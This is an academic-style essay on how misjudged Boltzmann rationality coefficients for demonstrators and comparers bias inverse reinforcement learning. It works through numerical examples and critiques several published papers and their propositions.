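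Longer trajectories can make comparisons more accurate, but they do not make a demonstrator's individual choices more accurate. Suppose that at each step she chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.1, and that her choice has no later effects. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the probabilities of her choices at each step. At β = 1, she takes the better action 52.5 per cent of the time, however long the task is. A person with β = 1 in both roles would therefore prefer a perfect 32-step trajectory to the worst possible one 96 per cent of the time, yet demonstrate little better than someone choosing at random. She would need β = 32 to take the better action 96 per cent of the time.

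Some of this dependence on length disappears if the designer divides each clip's total reward by its number of steps. At every length, the gap between the clips is then 0.1 and a coefficient of 10 gives an accuracy of 73 per cent. For two clips of T steps, applying β to average rewards is the same as applying β/T to total rewards. If a learner averages rewards over 32-step clips but sums them over demonstrations, and sets both coefficients to 1, its comparisons in effect have a coefficient of 1/32, and the coefficient ratio is 32 rather than 1.

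When the clips differ in length, averaging can also change which one scores higher. If the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, a 10-step route totals −10 and a 20-step route totals −20, but both average −1, and changing the coefficient cannot restore the difference.

### Models of the demonstrator

The formula for demonstrations also affects what β_D means. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a single choice among whole trajectories. Ghosal and colleagues object that a person can't choose a trajectory in advance when chance affects where each move leads, because she has to respond to what happens. They therefore model her actions one at a time, as *MAVRL* does.

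Both methods use Ramachandran and Amir's rule, under which an action's probability is proportional to exp(β·Q), but they define Q differently. *MAVRL* uses optimal Q-values, the total reward expected from an action if every later choice is perfect. Ghosal and colleagues use soft Q-values, the total reward expected if the person keeps choosing noisily, plus a bonus for the entropy of her later choices.

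Suppose the kitchen has two forks. Turning left at the first leads to route A (reward 1). Turning right leads to a second fork, where the robot takes either B (reward 0.5) or C (reward 0). The optimal Q-values at the first fork are 1 for left and 0.5 for right, because a perfect chooser who turned right would then take B. At β = 1, a demonstrator who chooses by these Q-values turns left with probability 0.622. In the whole-trajectory model, the demonstrator chooses among A, B and C all at once, so the probability of turning left is 0.506, as before. In the soft model, the right turn has a value of 0.974, the sum of an average reward of 0.311 and an entropy bonus of 0.663, and the probability of turning left is again 0.506.

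| Model | A at β = 1 | A at β = 2 | A at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.918 |
| Soft Q-values, as Ghosal and colleagues define them | 0.506 | 0.526 | 0.794 |
| Optimal Q-values | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.924 |

The whole-trajectory and soft models agree at β = 1 because of how the soft Q-values are defined. The usual definition divides the entropy bonus by β, which gives each action probability exp(β(Q − V)), where V is the soft value of the state. If moves have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, Q is the immediate reward plus the V of the next state. Multiplying the probabilities along a path then cancels the intermediate values and leaves exp(β × total reward) divided by a constant, which is the whole-trajectory formula. Ghosal and colleagues print a definition that does not divide the bonus by β, so the models match only at β = 1. At higher coefficients,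 the bonus is too large and draws the demonstrator towards the fork with more routes.

The models' predictions differ more as the number of inferior routes grows. If the right turn led to 999 routes, all worse than A by one unit, a demonstrator with β = 1 would take A 0.27 per cent of the time under the whole-trajectory model. Under the optimal-Q model she would take A 73 per cent of the time, because the right turn counts as a single option with the value of its best route.

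An estimate of β therefore depends on the model used to fit it. If the kitchen demonstrator follows the optimal-Q model with β = 1, fitting the whole-trajectory formula to many of her demonstrations gives an estimate of about 1.6. *MAVRL* uses the symbol β in its formulas for both demonstrations and comparisons. In the demonstration formula, β multiplies the Q-value of a single action, while in the comparison formula it multiplies the total discounted reward of a trajectory, so equal values would not mean that the demonstrator and the comparer are equally reliable.

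### Options the demonstrator did not have

In a comparison, the learner knows both options, but it has to guess what a demonstrator could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The controls are difficult, and even her best attempt spills 75 per cent of the coffee. The robot has two candidate rewards, one for keeping the coffee in the cup and one for spilling it. If it assumes she could have shown any trajectory, it infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

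Suppose the reward is either the share of coffee kept or the share spilled, and the robot assumes she had five options, from spilling nothing to spilling everything in steps of 25 per cent. Her demonstration then favours the spilling reward by 1.65 to 1 at β = 1, and by 12 to 1 at β = 5. If the robot knew that her only alternative was to spill everything, the same demonstration would favour keeping the coffee by 1.28 to 1 at β = 1. Without that knowledge, lowering β̂_D makes the robot less confident in the wrong reward, but it still favours that reward at any positive value.

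A designer who assumes the wrong choice set can also underestimate the coefficient. Suppose the designer knows that a person wants to keep the coffee and estimates β_D from her demonstrations. If she can keep at most 75 per cent and does so every time, she chooses perfectly among her own options, so her true coefficient is infinite. But the best-fitting coefficient over the five assumed options is 2.3. A person who can keep at most half appears to choose at random, with β = 0, and one who can keep only a quarter gets a coefficient of −2.3. All three might still judge comparisons perfectly. The difference between their estimated β_D and β_C would then reflect their skill with a joystick rather than how noisily they choose.

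The pattern of errors can help to tell the two explanations apart. A demonstrator with β = 2.3 and all five options would keep all the coffee 46 per cent of the time and occasionally spill most of it, whereas the limited demonstrator spills exactly a quarter every time. A scattered shortfall therefore suggests noise. A consistent one suggests missing options, though it could also come from a consistent bias in what the demonstrator tries to do.

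The robot will never know exactly which options a demonstrator had, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it should assume too many or too few. They analyse a demonstrator with infinite β, whose choices act as hard constraints on the reward. Adding options can only eliminate reward functions, so a learner that overestimates the demonstrator's abilities is at least as confident as one that knows them. In the worst case, it becomes certain of the wrong reward. A learner that underestimates those abilities is more cautious. In the worst case it learns nothing, because if it assumes the demonstration was the only option, that choice is consistent with every reward function.

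Jonnavittula and Losey therefore recommend assuming too few options. Waiting for the person to reveal her limits would take too long. With two options one unit apart and β = 5, the chance that she shows the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is 29 per cent. Their method instead generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding noise to the path, using fewer joystick inputs or keeping the inputs steadier. Ten students then taught a robot arm three tasks, including carrying a cup and stacking a marker. The method recovered the intended reward more accurately, and with less regret, than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything. However, every task in the study made it hard for people to show what they wanted, and assuming full ability should do worst in such tasks. The method also needs tuning that may depend on the environment.

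Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the opposite advice. They simulated people who always chose the best path available to them across grids with lava, and measured the learner's regret relative to a learner that knew the true options. When the person could show the best path overall, assuming she had too many options lowered average regret by 0.04, although individual cases varied widely, and assuming she had too few raised it by the same amount. When she could not show the best path, assuming too many raised regret by 0.23. Regret was by far the highest, averaging 2.06, when the learner assumed she had the best path, which she lacked, and left out some of the paths she did have. Her demonstration could then be the worst option in the assumed set, leading the learner to infer the opposite of what she wanted.

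In the coffee example, if the robot also forgets that she could have spilled everything, the evidence for the spilling reward at β = 1 rises from 1.65:1 to 2.1:1. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that small sets make the robot cautious, but their result holds only if the person could have shown everything in the set. A small set that includes options beyond her abilities can do more harm than a large one.

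The two papers also differ on confidence. Freedman and colleagues' learners tended to be underconfident when they assumed too many options and overconfident when they assumed too few, while Jonnavittula and Losey found the reverse. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof covers only infinite β, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they found the same pattern in simulations with finite coefficients. The effect probably depends on which options the learner adds or omits. Neither rule is safe without some knowledge of what the person can do.

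Generating a choice set from the demonstrations also makes β_D harder to estimate. If most of the generated alternatives are worse than what the person demonstrated, she will seem almost perfectly rational, however noisy her choices were.

### When a comparison is meaningful

Comparing β_D with β_C makes sense only if the designer states the choice set for each source, the units of reward and the model of the demonstrator. The units include whether the learner sums or averages reward over steps and how it scales the reward function. The ratio of the coefficients does not depend on the overall reward scale only if both sources measure reward in the same way, and even then it depends on the choice sets and the demonstrator model. A value of β from a study that fixes the size of the reward, as Ghosal and colleagues do, cannot be used in a study with a different reward scale.

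Once these things are stated, a designer can test "β_D = β_C" as a hypothesis about behaviour by fitting β to a person's comparisons and using it to predict her demonstrations. With 1,000 options, the reward gaps used earlier and both coefficients set to 1, the whole-trajectory model predicts that someone who gets 73 per cent of comparisons right will show the best option about once in 370 attempts. If she shows it half the time, her β_D is about 6.9.

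The coefficients describe a person using a particular interface. In a user study by Ghosal and colleagues, demonstrators steered a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Comparers had unlimited time and could see how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. Under those conditions, a lower demonstration coefficient (β_D) would not show that people understood the reward less well when demonstrating.

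## How misjudged coefficients bias the learned reward

A designer who sets both coefficients to 1 can end up with the wrong trade-off between two features, and more data will not correct it. In an invented example, a robot's reward depends on two features, each with a true weight of 1. All the routes open to the demonstrator score the same on the second feature, so demonstrations provide information only about the first. Comparisons provide information only about the second. The demonstrator is noisy, with β_D = 0.5, and the comparer is more reliable, with β_C = 2.

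Each source determines only the product of its coefficient and the reward. With enough data, this product comes to 0.5 for the first feature and 2 for the second. A robot that assumes β̂ = 1 for both sources takes these products to be the weights, so it learns (0.5, 2) instead of (1, 1), and further data only makes it more certain of the wrong weights. If an option gains 2 units of the first feature and loses 1 unit of the second, it is worth 2 − 1 = 1, but the robot values it at 1 − 2 = −1 and turns it down.

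When each feature has its own source, the learned weight is the true weight multiplied by β/β̂. Here each weight is off by a factor of 2, in opposite directions, so the trade-off between the two features is off by a factor of 4. A designer who assumed 0.25 for the demonstrator and 1 for the comparer would also get both coefficients wrong, but their ratio would be right, so the robot would learn (2, 2) and rank every pair of options correctly.

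Treating a demonstrator as less reliable can make the feature she demonstrates more important in the learned reward. Suppose the designer knows both coefficients but halves β̂_D to 0.25 as a precaution. The first weight doubles, and the robot learns (2, 1). It now rejects an option that loses 1 unit of the first feature and gains 1.5 units of the second, although the option is worth 0.5 under the true reward. As with the kitchen comparisons, the learner infers larger rewards from the same data when it assumes the source is noisier.

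### When the prior outweighs the data

A lower coefficient reduces a source's influence on the learned reward, as many people expect, when the data are few and the prior is strong. With enough data, it has the opposite effect. To see both effects, suppose each demonstration is a choice between two routes that differ by one unit of the first feature. With β_D = 0.5 and a true weight of 1, the demonstrator takes the better route 62 per cent of the time. The learner starts with a Gaussian prior on the weight, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the most probable weight after seeing choices in exactly that proportion.

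| Demonstrations | Weight if β̂_D = 0.25 | Weight if β̂_D = 0.5 (true) | Weight if β̂_D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 10 demonstrations, halving β̂_D from its true value lowers the estimated weight from 0.38 to 0.26, because choices provide less evidence when the person is assumed to be noisier, and the prior keeps the estimate near zero. With 100 demonstrations, the same change raises the estimate from 0.86 to 1.20. In this example, the estimate is largest when β̂_D is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Lowering β̂_D raises the estimate until β̂_D reaches that value, then reduces it. A designer who lowers a coefficient to reduce a source's influence may therefore get that effect in a pilot study but the opposite effect with the full dataset.

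More data weakens the prior's influence but doesn't change the assumed coefficient, so a wrong coefficient should matter more as the dataset grows. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a Bayesian method for learning from demonstrations, reports a grid-world test consistent with this. The experimenters chose four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour, and trained the method with every combination of true and assumed values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. The coefficient explained more of the variation in the results when there were more demonstrations.

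### The argument for assuming a low coefficient

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. They support this advice with three propositions and a set of simulations, all of which consider one source of feedback at a time.

Their first proposition is that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every finite β̂, so a low β̂ does no harm. They start from the fact that the chosen option c has the highest true reward, and conclude that the true reward function maximises exp(β̂ · r(c)). They treat this expression as the likelihood.

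The argument fails at two steps. It starts from a comparison of different options under one reward function but draws a conclusion about different reward functions on one option. The proof also leaves out the normalising sum, so exp(β̂ · r(c)) is not the likelihood. A small example shows that the proposition is false. Take two options with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and true weights (0.8, 0.6), which have length 1 as in Ghosal and colleagues' grid worlds. The first option is better by 0.2, so a perfectly rational person chooses it. At β̂ = 1, the true weights give this choice a probability of 0.55, but the weights (1, 0) give it 0.73. The best-fitting weights of length 1 are (0.71, −0.71), which give it 0.80 and make the second feature harmful.

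At a lower β̂, the rival fits only slightly better than the true weights, by a factor of 1.06 at β̂ = 0.1 compared with 1.46 at β̂ = 1. But lowering β̂ doesn't help a robot that acts on the average of its beliefs, as in the simulations. If it starts with equal belief in every direction, its average after this one choice points towards (0.71, −0.71) at any positive β̂. Varied questions do help, because if the pairs differ in every direction equally often, a perfect comparer's answers fit the true direction best, whatever positive β̂ the learner assumes. The proposition is therefore a reasonable guide for varied questions but a poor one for a handful of similar questions.

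In their second proposition, Ghosal and colleagues claim that the robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases, meaning that the entropy of its beliefs falls. Their proof covers β̂ = 0, where the feedback has no effect, and the limit of infinite β̂, where it becomes a hard constraint. Between these extremes, confidence need not rise steadily. If two candidate reward functions both favour the chosen option, one by 1 unit and the other by 0.1, the robot's beliefs are 50:50 at β̂ = 0, about 61:39 at β̂ = 5, and 50:50 again in the limit. Confidence does generally rise with β̂ when the candidates disagree about which option is best.

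The third proposition states that if a person chooses an option worse than the best by a gap g, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β̂g). This bound is correct and falls exponentially as β̂ rises, but the probability itself can rise first. With three routes worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the probability of choosing the second is 0.33 at β̂ = 0, 0.40 at β̂ = 1, 0.38 at β̂ = 5 and 0.12 at β̂ = 20. A high β̂ is thus most dangerous when people make large mistakes. The damage also depends on whether a rival reward function rates the mistaken choice highly, since the learner's beliefs depend on how candidate reward functions compare.

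The simulations provide better evidence than the first proposition. Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway along its planned trajectory. The simulated people were Boltzmann-rational with various true values of β, and the learner received five pieces of feedback before choosing a policy (a rule for acting in every state). One learner always used β̂ = 1, another used a value fitted to separate data, and a third used the true value. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 matches a robot given the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour.

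When people were much noisier than β = 1, the learner with the default value had much higher regret than the other two. When people were more reliable than β = 1, so that the default was too low, all three learners performed about equally well. A related test with short-sighted demonstrators had a similar result. Lowering the default to 0.5 brought its performance closer to that of the fitted value, and raising it to 5 made its performance worse.

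The squared error of the learned weights was higher when the default was too low, even though regret was not. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to rewards that differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour. Another likely cause is that the robot acts on the average of its beliefs. The candidate weight vectors all have length 1, so averaging vectors that point in different directions gives one shorter than 1. A low β̂ leaves the beliefs more spread out, which shortens the average and increases the squared error without changing which path is best.

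### Why one source can tolerate any coefficient

A theoretical result appears to contradict these findings. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner using the Boltzmann model can assume any positive coefficient and still recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. (They call β a temperature, but in their formula it multiplies the Q-value, so it is the rationality coefficient.)

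In their framework, a behavioural model is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person's policy comes from applying the true model to the true reward. The learner infers a reward that would produce the same policy under its own model. That model is robust to an error if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one. Under the stricter of their two definitions, rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

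The theorem relies on optimal Q-values growing in proportion to the reward. A person with coefficient β and reward r therefore behaves exactly like a person with coefficient β̂ and reward (β/β̂)r, which ranks policies in the same order. Conversely, if two Boltzmann policies match, their Q-values must agree up to the factor β/β̂ and a constant for each state. Skalse and Abate show that rewards related in this way always rank policies identically. The theorem still holds if the true coefficient varies from one reward function to another. The argument fails for the soft Q-values in Ghosal and colleagues' paper, because their entropy bonus does not scale with the reward.

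A misjudged coefficient is the only error that preserves the whole ranking of policies. A broader class of errors preserves the best policies whenever the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. A learner that assumes perfect choices, the limit of infinite β, has no such protection against any error in its model. Skalse and Abate also prove that the guarantee fails if the learner has the wrong discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result for the coefficient. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures how far apart two rewards are and also finds that any error in the coefficient is tolerable, but no error in the discount rate is.

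The theorem and the simulations differ in two respects, the first being the scale of the reward. Skalse and Abate's learner can shrink or stretch the reward to make up for a wrong β̂, but Ghosal and colleagues' learner cannot because it considers only weight vectors of length 1. Suppose a comparer with β = 1 and true weights (0.8, 0.6) answers an unlimited number of questions. In half of them, the options differ only by one unit of the first feature, and in the other half, only by one unit of the second. The table shows the best-fitting weights.

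| β̂ | Length fixed at 1 | Length free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.79, 0.61) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| 1 (true) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.85, 0.53) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| 5 | (0.99, 0.17) | (0.16, 0.12) |

With a free length, the first weight is always four-thirds of the second, which is the correct ratio. With a fixed length, an assumed coefficient of 5 nearly eliminates the second feature. The fitted model must then predict very reliable answers about at least one feature, and it fits the data least badly by doing so for only one. A low β̂ does little harm here, in line with Ghosal and colleagues' advice, but it can do more in other cases. If the comparer's true coefficient were 10 and the learner assumed 1, the fitted weights would be about (0.71, 0.71), because the answers about both features would be nearly perfect and the fit could not show which feature mattered more. The bias also depends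 on the choice of questions. If the pairs differed in every direction equally often, fixing the length would not bias the direction of the weights at any β̂.

Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of possible rewards leaves their results largely unchanged. However, their definition of robustness requires that some reward in the set could produce the observed policy under the learner's model. When a few weights determine the reward and the weight vector has a fixed length, a wrong β̂ usually violates this requirement, so the guarantee no longer applies.

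The amount of data also differs, since Skalse and Abate describe what a learner converges to with unlimited data, while the simulations gave it five pieces. Suppose a comparer with β = 1 answers the same question five times, and the learner is deciding between two reward functions, one that favours option A by one unit and one that favours C by one unit. She has a 12 per cent chance of answering wrongly at least three times. If she answers wrongly exactly three times, a learner with β̂ = 1 assigns the wrong reward function a probability of 73 per cent, while one with β̂ = 5 assigns it 99.3 per cent. With unlimited answers, both learners would become certain of the right reward function.

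Whether a wrong coefficient counts as a problem depends on how we measure the error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the squared distance between the learned and the true parameters, so a reward with the right proportions but the wrong scale counts as wrong. The paper relates this distance to the error in the model of the person, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much worse the assumed model predicts the person's choices than the true one does.

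Their first result is discouraging because it shows that when actions are continuous, for any dataset and assumed model, some demonstrator differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence but gives demonstrations that lead to a very large error in the reward. They acknowledge that their example is contrived. They multiply the demonstrator's preference for actions in a tiny interval around the observed one by a billion, but only for some values of the reward parameter. Someone whose choices vary smoothly with the reward would not behave like this.

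The second result rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of every action has a curvature of at least c as a function of the parameters. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence. We can apply this bound to a single demonstrated feature with a true weight of 1 and β_D = 0.5, where each demonstration is a choice between routes that differ by one unit.

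| β̂_D | Learned weight | KL divergence | Squared error | Bound, for weights from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.007 | 1 | 1.02 |

The underestimate predicts the demonstrator's choices better at the true weight, but the squared error in its learned weight is four times as large. The curvature c shrinks with the square of β̂_D, so a small error in predicting choices produces a large error in the reward. On a ratio scale, the two learned weights are equally far from the truth. The experiments by Hong and colleagues cover people who misunderstand how the world responds or undervalue the future, as well as the actual behaviour of ten people playing a landing game. Reward error fell as the assumed model came closer to the true one, but these experiments did not vary the coefficient.

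### Whether to err low with two sources

A wrong coefficient does not harm the ranking of options when there is one source and the scale is free, but it can do a lot of harm when there are two sources, because each has its own scale and the learner has to reconcile them. The advice to err low does not settle what to do, because underestimating the demonstrator's coefficient is, apart from scale, the same mistake as overestimating the comparer's. In the opening example, halving β̂_D gives weights of (2, 1) and doubling β̂_C gives (1, 0.5), which rank every option identically. Neither direction is therefore safer when data is unlimited and the scale is free.

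Misjudged coefficients can bias the learned reward even when its scale is fixed. Suppose the learner in that example must keep the weight vector at its true length, √2, and receives equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons. Each is a choice between two options that differ by one unit of a feature. If the learner assumes that both rationality coefficients are 1, it learns weights of roughly (0.40, 1.36). It still rejects the option that gains 2 units of the first feature and loses 1 of the second.

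How much harm the wrong ratio does depends on how differently the sources cover the features. In the example they don't overlap at all, which is the worst case. Keep the same coefficients and free the scale again, but let some choices from each source concern the other feature:

| Share of each source's choices about its main feature | Learned weights | Value of the option (truly 1) |
|---|---|---|
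| 100% | (0.50, 2.00) | −1.00 |
| 90% | (0.61, 1.77) | −0.55 |
| 70% | (0.85, 1.41) | 0.29 |
| 50% | (1.11, 1.11) | 1.11 |

At 50 per cent, the two sources still imply different sizes for the weights, but the difference is equal for both weights, so the learned trade-off is correct. A designer who cannot estimate the coefficients could therefore reduce the risk by asking for comparisons about the same features that people demonstrate.

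Erring low is more useful when the learner has little data and a fixed list of candidate rewards, because an overestimate lets a few mistakes from one source outweigh good evidence from the other. For example, a demonstration might favour the true reward function by 20 to 1, while the comparer described earlier gave three wrong answers and two right ones. If the learner assumes β̂_C = 1, the comparisons favour the wrong function by 2.7 to 1, and the true one stays ahead by about 7 to 1. If it assumes β̂_C = 5, the comparisons favour the wrong function by 148 to 1, which puts the wrong one ahead by about 7 to 1.

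A cautious designer can get some of this protection without distorting the trade-off by lowering both coefficients by the same factor. This preserves their ratio and makes the learner less confident when the reward's scale is fixed. If the scale is free and the data plentiful, it does not change the ranking. The designer still needs a reasonable estimate of the ratio, which setting both coefficients to 1 by default does not provide.

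### Choosing questions with the wrong coefficients

A learner that chooses its own questions uses the coefficients twice, first to predict which question will be most informative and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these roles by comparing four learners. One had the correct coefficients for both steps, one only for choosing questions, one only for interpreting answers, and one used the default for both. Each could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops.

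In the first setting, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, and the default was 1. An extra unit of reward therefore multiplied the odds of a demonstrator's choice by 1.1 and the odds of a comparer's choice by about 22,000, while the default coefficient implied a factor of 2.7 for both. The coefficients used for choosing questions had a large effect here, because a learner with the correct values asked for comparisons. Interpreting the answers with β̂ = 1 then underestimated the comparer's rationality, which did less harm.

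In the second setting, demonstrations were the most reliable source, with a coefficient of 1, compared with 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The default learner, which assumed a coefficient of 10, still asked mostly for demonstrations, which happened to be the right choice. The larger problem was that it interpreted the demonstrations as if demonstrators with β_D = 1 rarely made mistakes.

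The default set the ratio of β_D to β_C to 1 in both settings, but the true ratio was 0.01 in the first and 2 in the second. The larger error in the first setting may partly explain why using the correct values to choose questions mattered more there. In a further setting, the default overestimated every coefficient, and comparisons were the most reliable source. Using the correct values to choose questions was again very important, and using them to interpret feedback mattered more than in the first setting. All these experiments fixed the length of the weights, so they do not show how the learners would compare if a wrong coefficient could change the scale.

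A wrong β̂ is easier to correct afterwards when the learner used it to interpret feedback than when the learner used it to choose which feedback to collect. A designer who gets a better estimate can refit the reward from the same data. But if the learner used its feedback budget on demonstrations from someone who acts almost at random, refitting cannot recover the comparisons it never collected.

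The same issue arises when comparisons correct a hand-written reward instead of supplementing demonstrations. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to add to such a reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, collects comparisons between the behaviour that the current reward produces and that of a reference policy. It fits the correction with a Bradley–Terry model whose coefficient is 1. Two further terms in the loss discourage changes where the original reward already agrees with the comparisons and, where it disagrees, favour lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred behaviour.

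Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made a simulated comparer's answers noisier by raising its temperature from 1 to 1.1 and then to 2, in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. Performance did not change at 1.1 but fell at 2. Doubling the temperature halves the true β_C to 0.5, so a comparer that judged a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 does so only 75 per cent of the time at 2.

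The test combines the effect of a misjudged coefficient with the effect of noisier answers. The learner presumably kept its coefficient of 1 while β_C fell to 0.5, so it overestimated the comparer's coefficient by a factor of 2 and inferred reward differences half as large as the true ones. These no longer match the fixed scale of the handwritten reward, and the extra loss terms penalise the changes that would correct the mismatch. Noisier answers also carry less information, even if the learner knows the new coefficient. For the pair that went from 90 to 75 per cent, the Fisher information about the size of the reward difference falls by nearly half, from 0.090 to 0.047. Repeating the test with a learner that assumes β̂_C = 0.5 would show how much of the loss comes from the misjudged coefficient.

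## Estimating the coefficients

A designer who does not want to leave both coefficients at 1 has to estimate them. Feedback about an unknown reward can determine only their ratio, because the reward's overall scale is arbitrary, and it can do so only if the demonstrations and comparisons bear on the same features. To learn the individual values, the designer has to fix the scale or use outside information.

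### What the data can reveal

Suppose a demonstrator repeatedly chooses between two routes and takes the better one 62 per cent of the time, while a comparer judging the same routes picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds of a correct choice are 0.49 for the demonstrator and 1.99 for the comparer. Each figure is that person's coefficient, β_D or β_C, multiplied by the same unknown reward gap. Dividing one by the other cancels the gap and gives a ratio of β_D to β_C of about 1 to 4. The coefficients themselves still depend on the gap. They would be about 0.5 and 2 if the gap were 1, and about 0.05 and 0.2 if it were 10.

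The estimate of β_C/β_D is fairly imprecise. With 100 choices from each person, an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 1.7 to 9.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the demonstrator. Her choices are close to chance, so a few more or fewer correct ones change her log-odds by a large proportion.

If the sources cover different features, the weights don't cancel, so the data can't determine the ratio of the coefficients. In the earlier example, where demonstrations concern only the first feature and comparisons only the second, the data determine only the products 0.5 and 2. Equal weights with a coefficient ratio of 1 to 4 fit these products exactly, and so do weights of 0.5 and 2 with equal coefficients. Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't remove the ambiguity, since weights of (0.71, 0.71) with coefficients of 0.71 and 2.83 fit as well as weights of (0.8, 0.6) with coefficients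 of 0.63 and 3.33.

However, even a small overlap helps a lot in estimating the coefficients. The table uses the same example, with 1,000 choices from each source and a true β_C/β_D of 4.

| Share of each source's choices about its main feature | Approximate 95% interval for β_C/β_D |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 to 5.3 |
| 90% | 2.8 to 5.7 |
| 99% | 1.6 to 10 |
| 100% | No estimate possible |

A designer can therefore get most of the available precision by using a tenth of the questions on the features that the other source covers. The same method works on the fitted products βθ when demonstrations involve more than two options, but the ratio then also depends on the assumed choice set and demonstrator model.

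### Calibration on known rewards

Calibration removes the ambiguity by supplying the reward. The designer tells a person which reward function r′ to pursue and records her feedback, which leaves β as the only unknown. Ghosal and colleagues choose the value that maximises the log-likelihood, which for each piece of feedback c is

β·r′(c) − log Σ exp(β·r′(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in the choice set.

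Setting the derivative to zero shows that β is best when the model's expected reward equals the person's average reward. Suppose a demonstrator in the kitchen is told to maximise the safety score, and shows route A three times, B once and C once. She earns 0.7 on average, and the model predicts the same average at β = 1.28. When the reward is known, the designer can therefore measure the average shortfall that determines β in the maximum-entropy derivation.

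The method fails if the person makes no mistakes, because the likelihood then keeps rising with β and the estimate is infinite. A comparer with β_C = 5 would have an 87 per cent chance of answering all 20 comparisons of A and C correctly. If the designer used the closer pair A and B instead, that chance would fall to 21 per cent. Calibration questions should therefore be hard enough for the person to get some of them wrong. A prior on β, or a cap, also keeps the estimate finite.

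Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations with four randomly chosen calibration rewards and five pieces of feedback on each. They report a mean error in the fitted coefficient of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops, and describe the procedure as highly accurate. They do not say which true coefficients these averages cover or how they measured the error. The error for comparisons looks too small if the comparer's β is near 1, because 20 comparisons leave a standard error of about a third of β even when every pair has the most informative gap. An average error of 0.06 would be plausible for a β of about 0.2. The error for demonstrations can be below this limit because each demonstration contains many moves.

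Ghosal and colleagues also tried calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the coloured grid world of their simulations. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen listed the reward for each colour, and reaching the goal within 25 steps earned another 250 points. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by using a fast, sliding marker, but set no time limit for comparisons. Participants could practise as much as they liked, then gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons.

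To test the method, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β̂ to a person's feedback on four of the five reward functions, then inferred the fifth as if it were unknown. Repeating this for every reward function and person gave 35 trials. They used a paired t-test to compare the results with those of a learner that assumed β̂ = 1.

| Feedback used to infer the reward | p-value for fitted against default β̂ |
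|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Both, with the learner choosing its queries | 0.0001 |

Fitting the coefficient improved the results for demonstrations, especially when the learner chose between the two types of feedback. For comparisons, the difference was not significant. Ghosal and colleagues explain that people answered comparisons almost perfectly, so the default was too low, and underestimating the coefficient had done little harm in their simulations.

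The p-values probably overstate the evidence. Five trials from the same person are not independent, and any two of them share three of their four calibration rewards. If the t-test treated all 35 trials as separate observations, it understated the uncertainty about how the method would work for other people. Because the order was fixed, everyone also had practice with the reward functions before the comparisons began, which may have widened the difference in reliability between the two tasks. Still, the study supports the claim that a person's errors on a few known rewards can help a learner interpret their feedback on another.

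The researchers had assigned that other reward too, so the study doesn't test whether a coefficient carries over to what a person wants for herself. β could be higher or lower in that case. To pursue an assigned reward, she has to read numbers off a list and add them up, whereas she may know at once which of two robot movements she herself prefers. But an assigned reward gives exact trade-offs, and she may never have decided how much speed she would give up for a little more distance from the table. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes researchers can get someone to adopt a reward function. They cite a driving simulator as a setting where such calibration has worked well, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere.

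Their simulations give some evidence about whether a β estimated under one assigned reward transfers to another when people make systematic errors. With unlimited data, they calculated the best-fitting β for every candidate reward function. For short-sighted demonstrators, β hardly changed from one reward to another, but it varied more for demonstrators who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. However, a stable β was not enough to recover the reward. At one extreme level of short-sightedness, β barely varied and the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely, yet a learner using it still did worse than one that knew the true bias, because many rewards explained the demonstrations equally well.

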